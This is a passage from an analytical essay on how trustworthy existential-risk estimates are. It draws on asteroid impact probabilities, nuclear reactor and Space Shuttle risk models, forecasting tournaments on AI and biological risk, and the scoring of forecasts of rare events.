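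The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how an estimate can change while the danger stays the same. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory once gave it a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, according to Particle.news' *Webb Data Rules Out Lunar Impact by Asteroid 2024 YR4*. The asteroid is only about 60 metres wide, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says it prompted the first warning from IAWN, the international network that tracks such threats. Further observations in 2025 ruled out an Earth impact but left a 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon in 2032. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out too in February 2026. NASA (2026) says the change came from better knowledge of the asteroid's position, not from a shift in its orbit.

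The probability of an impact can rise before it falls as observations narrow the asteroid's possible path. Suppose the asteroid could cross Earth's orbit anywhere along a 400,000-kilometre line, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 3%. If new observations rule out half the line but not Earth's position, the chance doubles to about 6%. If the next observations rule out Earth's position, it falls to zero. A miss doesn't make the 3% forecast wrong, since about 97 in 100 asteroids with that probability should miss.

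### What detection costs per life saved

Newberry calculates the cost of saving a life through detection as:

cost per life = cost of the survey / (P × D × A)

P is the probability of an impact in the next century, D is the expected number of deaths, and A is the chance that advance detection averts them. For a global catastrophe, he uses a cost of $600 million, a 1-in-5,000 chance of impact, 1.9 billion deaths and a 1-in-20 chance of averting them. The cost per life saved is then about $31,600. This is far below the roughly $9 million at which governments commonly value a life, but about nine times the $3,500 figure he uses for the best traditional charities.

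In the extinction case, the probability of impact falls to 1 in 1.5 million and the expected loss rises to 10¹² lives, or 1% of 10¹⁴ future people. The cost is then $18,000 per life. Newberry's figures imply that each dollar spent saved about 500 million future lives if humanity spreads through the Solar System.

Newberry chose the 1-in-20 chance as a placeholder because the evidence on averting an impact is poor and discussing deflection in detail might spread dangerous information. So even in this well-studied case, the estimate relies on a guess about how likely detection is to save lives.

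Newberry also estimates that finding the remaining large asteroids for $1.2 billion would cost $75,000 per life, but he assumes that detection would remove almost the whole risk. Restoring the 1-in-20 factor raises the cost to $1.5 million. His figure for extinction is just under $1,800 per life, because he treats the 1-in-150-million risk as a risk of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the risk of an impact and apply both the 1% and the 5%. The Global Priorities Institute gives the resulting risk reduction as 1 in 300 billion. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that comes to $3.6 million per life, 2,000 times Newberry's figure.

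For past work, Greaves and MacAskill take Newberry's assumptions but use a cost of $71 million, which covers the survey up to 2012. They conclude that every $100 lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10¹⁴ future lives, this saves 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 spent on malaria nets. With Newberry's $600 million, which includes later spending, it saves about 0.006, and the nets save four times as many. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the survey saves far more lives than the nets at either cost.

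### Testing deflection

NASA tested the second step in 2022, a year after Newberry wrote. Its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid's moon about 150 metres wide, at about 14,000 miles an hour. Nugent and colleagues report that the collision changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. They think a similar mission could prevent an impact by an object roughly the size of Dimorphos, given years to decades of warning.

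A rough calculation shows why the warning has to be so long. If a lone asteroid received the same push, the change in speed would move it about 80 kilometres from its expected position in a year. The push would also change how long the asteroid takes to circle the Sun, which would roughly triple the displacement. Moving it by the radius of the Earth would take about 26 years.

DART is good evidence that we could deflect an asteroid that could destroy a city, but much weaker evidence that we could deflect one that threatens everyone. At the same density, a one-kilometre asteroid has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed only about 1/300 as much. For a 10-kilometre asteroid, the factor is about 300,000. The test therefore does little to replace Newberry's 5% with a measured value.

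### Where the physics ends

Even a deflection method that works has to be ready in time. American law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. By August 2025 it had found 11,373, or about 45%, and estimated that 14,000 remained. The Washington Times (2026) reports that humanity currently has no way to deflect an asteroid, despite the DART test. Being ready requires funding for telescopes and for a spacecraft that will probably never be needed.

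Governments also have to decide early. When 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, a deflection mission had about a 97% chance of being unnecessary. Waiting for better observations would have been sensible, but if they had shown that the asteroid would hit, the wait would have used up time the mission needed. If a mission has a 50% chance of working and governments have a 20% chance of launching it in time, A is only 10%, and the 20% can't be calculated from orbital mechanics.

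The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a more serious problem in 1994. A system that can push a dangerous asteroid away from Earth might also push a harmless one towards it. Even a perfect defence against large asteroids would only remove the remaining natural risk of a global catastrophe, about 1 in 133,000 this century. If the chance of someone misusing the system to cause such a catastrophe is higher than that, building it increases the total risk.

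The survey's success strengthens this argument, because deflection can reduce the natural risk by less when that risk is already smaller. But steering a large asteroid into Earth would be very hard, and other countries might notice in time to respond. There is no record of such attempts from which to calculate the odds, so even for asteroids, estimating the probability of causing a catastrophe requires political judgement.

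### Four features of a well-founded estimate

Four features make the astronomical part of the estimate trustworthy, and other estimates of existential risk can be compared with it on each.

- **An agreed mechanism.** Astronomers all use the same laws of motion, so new observations of an orbit push their estimates in the same direction.
- **Many small cases.** Thousands of small impacts and tens of thousands of known asteroids give researchers something to test their models on before a large impact happens.
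- **Repeated measurement.** Different teams have counted the asteroids again and again, which is how they found the rounding error and corrected the old total of 2,000.
- **A testable intervention.** DART showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's motion, and by how much.

The impact rate and the number of undiscovered asteroids have the first three features. Deflection has the first and fourth, but only for asteroids the size of Dimorphos. The chance that a large impact would cause extinction has not been tested directly, and the chance that governments would act in time has none of the four features. A donor should therefore have much more confidence in the estimate of the remaining risk, 1 in 133,000, than in any estimate of how much her money would lower it.

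## Whether explicit models have given accurate probabilities

Astronomers can check an impact model against thousands of small impacts. Most explicit models of catastrophe have no such record, but engineers have estimated the risk of accidents in nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, and accidents later happened in both. These short records give some idea of how far such estimates can be trusted.

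### Reactor accidents

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, American officials in 1957 estimated the chance of one severe type of reactor accident at about 1 in a million per reactor per year. They had little more than a poll of experts to go on, and admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with fault trees and event trees. Sixty people took three years and about $4 million to trace the ways a reactor's fuel could overheat and melt. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. They could not prove that their list of accidents was complete, but they thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

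Seven months before the study appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, yet the study did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents. An appendix tried to calculate how close Browns Ferry had come to a core melt, and put the chance that four valves would have failed earlier than they did at 63%. This assumed that the valves failed at random, when they had run out of compressed air. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) points out that the same reasoning gives a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

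The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked Lewis and colleagues to review the whole study. They found the method sound but could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. The study had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, such as a fire, but it had left out the ability of trained staff to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry. They were sure only that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error. The Commission then withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

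Defenders of the study thought the review was too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were too low by at most a factor of four and were probably too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, compared the core-melt figure with operating experience and concluded that it "cannot be an underestimation".

Later accidents suggest that it was. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The ratio depends on whether Fukushima is counted as one melt or, as in the third row below, each of the three reactors that melted there is counted separately.

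| What is counted | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| The two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Five melted reactors in 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 3,000 | About 7 times |
| The one accident from a cause the study covered | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

Benjamin and colleagues put only Fukushima in the last row. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept the operators from seeing what was wrong, and at Chernobyl the operators took dangerous actions that risk models of the time left out. On this reading, the study estimated the causes on its list fairly well and went wrong by omitting others. That is plausible but depends on how one classifies a single accident. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated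 risk too.

Three accidents are also too few to show how large the error was. If the study's figure were right, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and three or more would happen about 4% of the time. The record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from slightly below the prediction to about 12 times as high. Chernobyl had a Soviet design, whereas the study covered only American water-cooled reactors. A fourfold error would fall within the study's stated margin, though a tenfold one would not.

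### Two losses in 135 flights

Before the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to collectSPACE. Big Think attributes the account of the managers' figure to the physicist Richard Feynman. A NASA director later said the agency's earlier estimate had been 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

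Benjamin and colleagues also list several formal analyses, including early ones by Wiggins and Weatherwax. Over the Shuttle's 135 flights, NASA lost *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Limited model, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
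| Later full models | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Engineers before *Challenger* | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of two losses would have been about 1 in a million. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes how NASA resisted probabilistic risk analysis at the time, so the managers' error is not evidence against explicit models. But Wiggins's formal analysis was also far too optimistic, and the engineers' rough judgement did as well as the full models that came later. The record does not show which of the remaining estimates was most accurate. Even at a risk of 1 in 234, two or more losses would happen 11% of the time, and any average risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19 is consistent with two losses.

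Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final model to estimate the risk on earlier flights. According to collectSPACE's account of NASA's analysis, the risk of losing the shuttle was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. These figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. Only one occurred, but the figures give about a 25% chance of one or none, so they could be right. This comparison is not an independent test of the model, because the analysts knew about both shuttle accidents when they built it.

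Benjamin and colleagues removed that knowledge, recalculated, and concluded that a detailed assessment just before *Challenger*'s last flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. In both accidents, a fault in one part of the vehicle damaged another. Hot gas from a leaking booster seal struck *Challenger*'s fuel tank, and foam from *Columbia*'s tank punctured its wing. Analysts who study each subsystem separately can easily miss such interactions.

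Well-meant changes also had effects that nobody had modelled. In the 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a safety directive. More foam then hit the Shuttle, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. Hamlin found that the overall risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes of risk, and fell significantly only after accidents revealed them.

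Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report the same problem with other rockets. New rockets fail significantly more often than risk assessments predict, because the models describe a mature rocket whose early faults the engineers have already fixed. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, early rockets of the Soyuz family failed about ten times as often as known causes would explain, and those of the Atlas family three times as often. Delta had almost no excess failures, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the unreliable parts.

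Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest adding a margin for unknown causes, ranging from zero for a system with a long record to nine times the known risk for new technology built in a great hurry. This range is sensible for rockets but would be hard to justify for an existential catastrophe, because it comes from programmes that could lose a rocket, find the fault and fly again. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical methods assume analysts can list most of the ways a system can fail, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for almost anything.

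### Experiments on splitting a problem

Analysts may overlook missing causes because a diagram looks complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw a full version with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and vandalism, plus "all other problems". Other groups saw versions with three of the named branches removed. All participants estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

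People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". People who saw one shortened version should have put 46.8% there to account for the missing branches, but they put only 14% and moved most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. The subjects made this mistake even though they knew about starting systems and ignition. This is worrying for anyone who asks experts to fill in the numbers on a diagram that somebody else has drawn.

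Splitting a problem can still help. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied estimates that people build by multiplying several smaller ones. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was an extreme number that people knew little about, but not on six easier ones. In their own experiments, with 280 subjects, ten problems and 1,078 estimates, splitting again helped with the extreme, uncertain quantities and often made the other estimates worse.

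Splitting an estimate into components can help because someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 100 may be able to estimate two components to within a factor of three each, which makes the combined error at most a factor of nine. If the direct guess was already within a factor of two, splitting only adds sources of error. Existential risk seems to be an extreme and uncertain problem, which favours splitting. However, MacGregor and Armstrong's problems had known answers, and people had some experience of the components, whereas few people have useful experience of how an AI system might take control of the world.

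### Ten steps at 80%

The number of steps can also affect the answer. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before. The probability of the catastrophe is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% each, it is 35%. It reaches 90% only if each step has a probability of about 99%, and many people hesitate to be that sure of anything. A writer can therefore make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

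An argument with many alternative routes has the opposite bias. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a total probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Someone who considers 10% modest for any single route can make disaster look likely by thinking of more routes. The total would be only 10% if the routes always occurred together.

The multiplication is correct in both cases. The objection is that people do not adjust their probabilities enough when someone divides the steps more finely, or forget to assume the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster who avoids both mistakes will get the same overall probability from three steps as from ten.

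Carlsmith warned that using six premises might have biased his 5% estimate. His three-premise version could not show whether it had, because he had made the two versions agree. A stronger test would be to give each version to a different group, so that nobody could make the totals match.

A survey of 42 people interested in AI risk offers a weaker test. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, asked them to estimate the probability of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and to estimate the overall probability directly. Their average estimates for the six steps multiply to 18.7%, while their average direct estimate was 23.2%. Splitting the question seems to have lowered the answer by only about a fifth, but the same people answered both versions, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

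### From 18.7% to 1.6%

The essay is better known for a much lower number. For each of the six questions, the essay picked one respondent's answer at random, so the six answers could come from different people. It multiplied them together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which is the 5,000th root of their product, was about 1.6%.

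The author explains that one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give at most 1.3%, however high the sixth is. He thinks people who estimate AI risk overlook this, and concludes that the risk is probably below 3%.

The low headline figure comes from the type of average used. When the draws are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, so it should stay near 18.7%. The essay puts it at perhaps 15%. For most decisions, the ordinary average is the relevant figure. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The catastrophe then has a 20% chance of happening, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use that figure rather than the geometric mean, which is only 2%.

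A geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine several people's opinions, because it gives less weight to very high ones. But then it would make more sense to combine each person's own total. The random draws create combinations of answers that may not match any respondent's beliefs. If people who expect safe AI to be difficult to build also expect dangerous AI to be difficult to contain, the draws remove that correlation. The author acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers are related.

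Geometric means are also very sensitive to low answers. The author changed any answer of 0% to 1%, since he could not otherwise convert it to odds. A single 0% left in the draws would have made the geometric mean zero.

He tried to check whether the number of steps was responsible by merging some of them, and the geometric mean hardly changed. This is a weak check because he merged steps by multiplying each respondent's existing answers. The geometric mean of products equals the product of the geometric means, so merging could not have changed the result except by chance. He would have had to ask people fewer questions to find out whether fewer steps would give a different answer.

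The essay's other main weakness is that it treats all six conditions as necessary. Any future that fails one of them counts as safe, even if an AI system could cause a catastrophe in some other way. The essay acknowledges that its model assumes only one such system ever exists. If there were ten, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

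The method would also make survival look unlikely if the chain listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there were six, and people gave the same answers about them, the geometric mean would be a 1.6% chance of survival. The essay makes a good case for showing the spread of opinion instead of a single number, but its 1.6% is not a good estimate of the risk.

### Whether models are better at ranking interventions

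A donor choosing between two projects may not need an accurate estimate of the total risk. Lewis and colleagues trusted the reactor study more on the relative importance of different accidents than on their absolute probabilities, and recommended using it to set priorities for research and inspection. Forty years later, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, still found that such models had defects, "notably when quantifying risk at an absolute overall level". The American regulator continues to use them, and Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe them as an important aid to its decisions.

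Some evidence supports this division of labour. The 1975 study identified a faulty arrangement of valves as the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and engineers fixed it in the reactors that had it. The study also found that small coolant leaks and human error mattered a great deal, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator had not changed its priorities to match. Six months after their review, a small leak that operators misunderstood led to the accident at Three Mile Island. But the study also ranked fire as unimportant, although there was a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975.

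In the car experiment, people who saw a shortened tree badly underestimated what was missing, but they ranked the visible branches in the same order as people who saw the full tree. A ranking of causes isn't enough to rank interventions, however, because the largest cause may be the hardest to address.

Comparisons can be more accurate than totals because some errors cancel. If a model makes every probability five times too low, a measure that looks twice as good as another is twice as good. An estimate of a measure's effect can also be correct when the model omits some causes. Suppose the known causes of an accident carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the omitted ones add another 4 in 20,000. A measure that halves the known risk lowers the total by 1 in 40,000 whether or not the model includes the other causes.

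But omissions can reverse a ranking when one measure works more broadly than another. Suppose better staff training would remove a fifth of the risk from every cause, known or not. In the model, training removes only 1 in 100,000, so halving the known risk looks two and a half times as good. In reality, training removes a fifth of 5 in 20,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is twice as good as halving the known risk. NASA adopted one such broader measure after *Columbia*, when it began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage. The photographs also helped protect the Shuttle against damage from tiny meteoroids. A model with a short list of causes tends to undervalue such measures.

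Neither the reactor record nor the Shuttle record tests whether models rank interventions correctly. Lewis and colleagues were giving their expert judgement, not an experimental result. To test this, someone would have to record how a model ranks several safety measures, apply them at different plants, and see which ones reduced accidents or the smaller failures that precede them. Reactors have enough minor failures to make this possible. For an existential catastrophe, researchers could at most test how well a model ranks measures by their effect on the early steps towards it.

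## Whether forecasts made without a model can be checked

A nuclear engineer can compare a model's predictions with the accidents that follow. Most people who estimate existential risk rely on judgement rather than a model, but good judgement can sometimes substitute for an explanation. A doctor who is usually right about which patients will recover deserves some trust even if she can't say how she knows. Forecasters might deserve similar trust about extinction if their record on other questions showed that they can judge such risks.

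### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Williams, in a post written with the Institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce a consensus.

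The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, mostly from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

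People within each group also disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the Institute offered money for persuading others. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because forecasts for 2100 would not be checked soon enough to embarrass them. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

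Some participants blamed the format. One recalled, in a comment on the Institute's announcement, waiting more than a week for replies from teammates who mostly used anonymous usernames. Other readers noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

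A better format might not have produced agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the participants' disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

A survey after the tournament split the AI question into two steps by asking participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. Most of the gap therefore seems to be about what would happen once such AI exists, the step forecasters have the least evidence about.

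### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the experts came closer. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

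| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much this should count. Each result favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. The ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but an AI system that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so the right figure is much lower. This figure also applies only to the speed of progress, and someone could have predicted all four results and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of AI.

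Both groups overestimated how fast climate technology would advance, but the superforecasters overestimated it by less than the experts did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

They also came closest in a later study of AI and biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

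| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in all three areas. This made them more accurate about hydrogen and the novices, but less accurate about AI. A forecaster who expects little change will be right about most questions in most years, and a simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual participants in the tournament. However, expecting little change doesn't help a forecaster decide whether AI will be one of the exceptions.

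Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, and taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The biology study had a similar result. The full panel's median probability for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the median among the 20% of panelists who had predicted the trial most accurately was 0.18%, a small difference compared with the range of opinion.

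Because of the lack of correlation, a donor can't choose between the high and low estimates of extinction risk by looking up who was right about hydrogen, though some estimates may still be better than others. With a causal model, she could at least pick out the questions about steps on the path to the catastrophe and give those more weight.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a perfect record on ordinary questions would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates small probabilities. Their argument depends on how people score forecasts.

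The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
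|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | Almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

If the event doesn't happen, someone who said 1% scores almost as well as someone who said 1 in a million, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000. A single unlucky forecast about an ordinary event worsens a forecaster's score by far more than the difference between those two scores.

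Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecast different events.

The cautious forecaster's habit matters only for the 1% of events that have a true probability below 1%. On those events it costs him an average of 0.0025 under the logarithmic score and 0.000033 under the Brier score. Averaged over all his forecasts, that is 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.3, and the average of N scores varies by about 0.3/√N. For luck to shrink to the size of the difference in skill, N must be roughly:

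logarithmic score: (0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 100 million

Brier score: (0.3 / 0.00000033)² ≈ 1 trillion

The calculation is right, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, luck affects their scores equally wherever they agree, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only the 1,000 or so questions about events with a probability below 1% help tell the forecasters apart, so the other 99,000 could be skipped. The cautious forecaster gives each of those 1,000 events a 1% chance, so he expects about ten to happen, but only about five will.

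Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to independent events that really have a 1-in-a-million chance will look wrong after about 300 questions, because if the forecasts were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could detect such a forecaster is therefore too strong. The claim is more plausible for smaller probabilities, since telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million this way takes about 30,000 questions. Their broader objection, that skill at predicting other events may not carry over to extinction, is stronger.

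They also worry that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of his range. But they say in a note that the score rewards him for reporting the mean of his range. The mean is also the right average for deciding how much to spend on prevention, so this incentive does not seem to be a fault.

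### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to be useful, or at all if extinction happens. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the whole subject as having slow feedback and few good early indicators. For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament's organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what others will say.

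The method assumes that people can get closer to the truth by working harder, and that they have no better way to predict the others' answers than to look for the truth themselves. In tests on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Researchers had data to study on those questions, and more work probably did bring people closer to the right answer.

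Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds after more work, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants can now easily predict each other's answers from its published medians. If everyone in a new tournament answered 0.38%, they would all receive perfect scores even if the true risk were 100 times higher or lower.

The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction risk. This would be good evidence for the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting others' views were also better at predicting extinction. But superforecasters may have scored higher simply because they know one another's opinions well. They earned their higher scores mainly by predicting other superforecasters' views, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts together.

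### Forecasts of how much an action helps

The tournament's forecasts concerned baseline risk, so they are of little help in deciding what to do. Participants did say how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI one. The superforecasters may have thought AI work was underfunded, but the organisers did not ask how much the money would lower the risk.

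The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking this in 2025. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumptions and then under various conditions.

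| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The last two rows imply a risk reduction of 0.85 percentage points. The survey's designers supplied much of a causal path, in which a non-expert needs instructions and genetic material, and the safeguards would make both harder to get. But the medians describe only the final outcome. They don't show how many people the experts expected to try, or how many of those each safeguard would stop, so a critic who doubts the 0.85 points can't tell which step to dispute.

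An expert may also confuse observing safeguards with introducing them, as in the earlier sprinkler example. Suppose governments are equally likely to cooperate well or badly on health, and that without safeguards the risk is 0.8% if they cooperate well and 1.7% if they don't, for an average of 1.25%. If safeguards halve the risk in both cases, introducing them would lower it to about 0.6%. But an expert who reasons that only cooperative governments would introduce safeguards would answer 0.4%, because she would attribute the effect of cooperation to the safeguards.

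Later events allow a rough check on the second row. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Institute and its partner SecureBio found that a model called o3 had done so by April 2025. If people believed their own conditional forecasts, their estimates should have risen from 0.3% towards 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after August 2025, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. This is some reason to doubt the 1.5%, although the panels were different, and some of the later participants may not have heard about o3's result or may have had other reasons for a low estimate.

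Parry and colleagues' conditional forecasts also fit together poorly. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if a future trial found that 5% of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did, or roughly 0.02 percentage points of risk for each extra percentage point of success. The panel had expected 27% to succeed in the original trial, then learned that only 5% had. At that rate, the result should have lowered its estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, more than the original estimate of 0.3%. The median fell only to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again did not change their estimate. Medians of separate questions don't have to agree exactly, but the gap suggests that people were not calculating the final risk from the steps.

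The trial is still better evidence about a causal step than any of these forecasts, because it assigned access to the AI at random. It found no significant benefit from models available in mid-2025. A similar trial could test whether a safeguard stops novices from getting useful instructions. Researchers would still have to judge how much that affects the chance of an epidemic.

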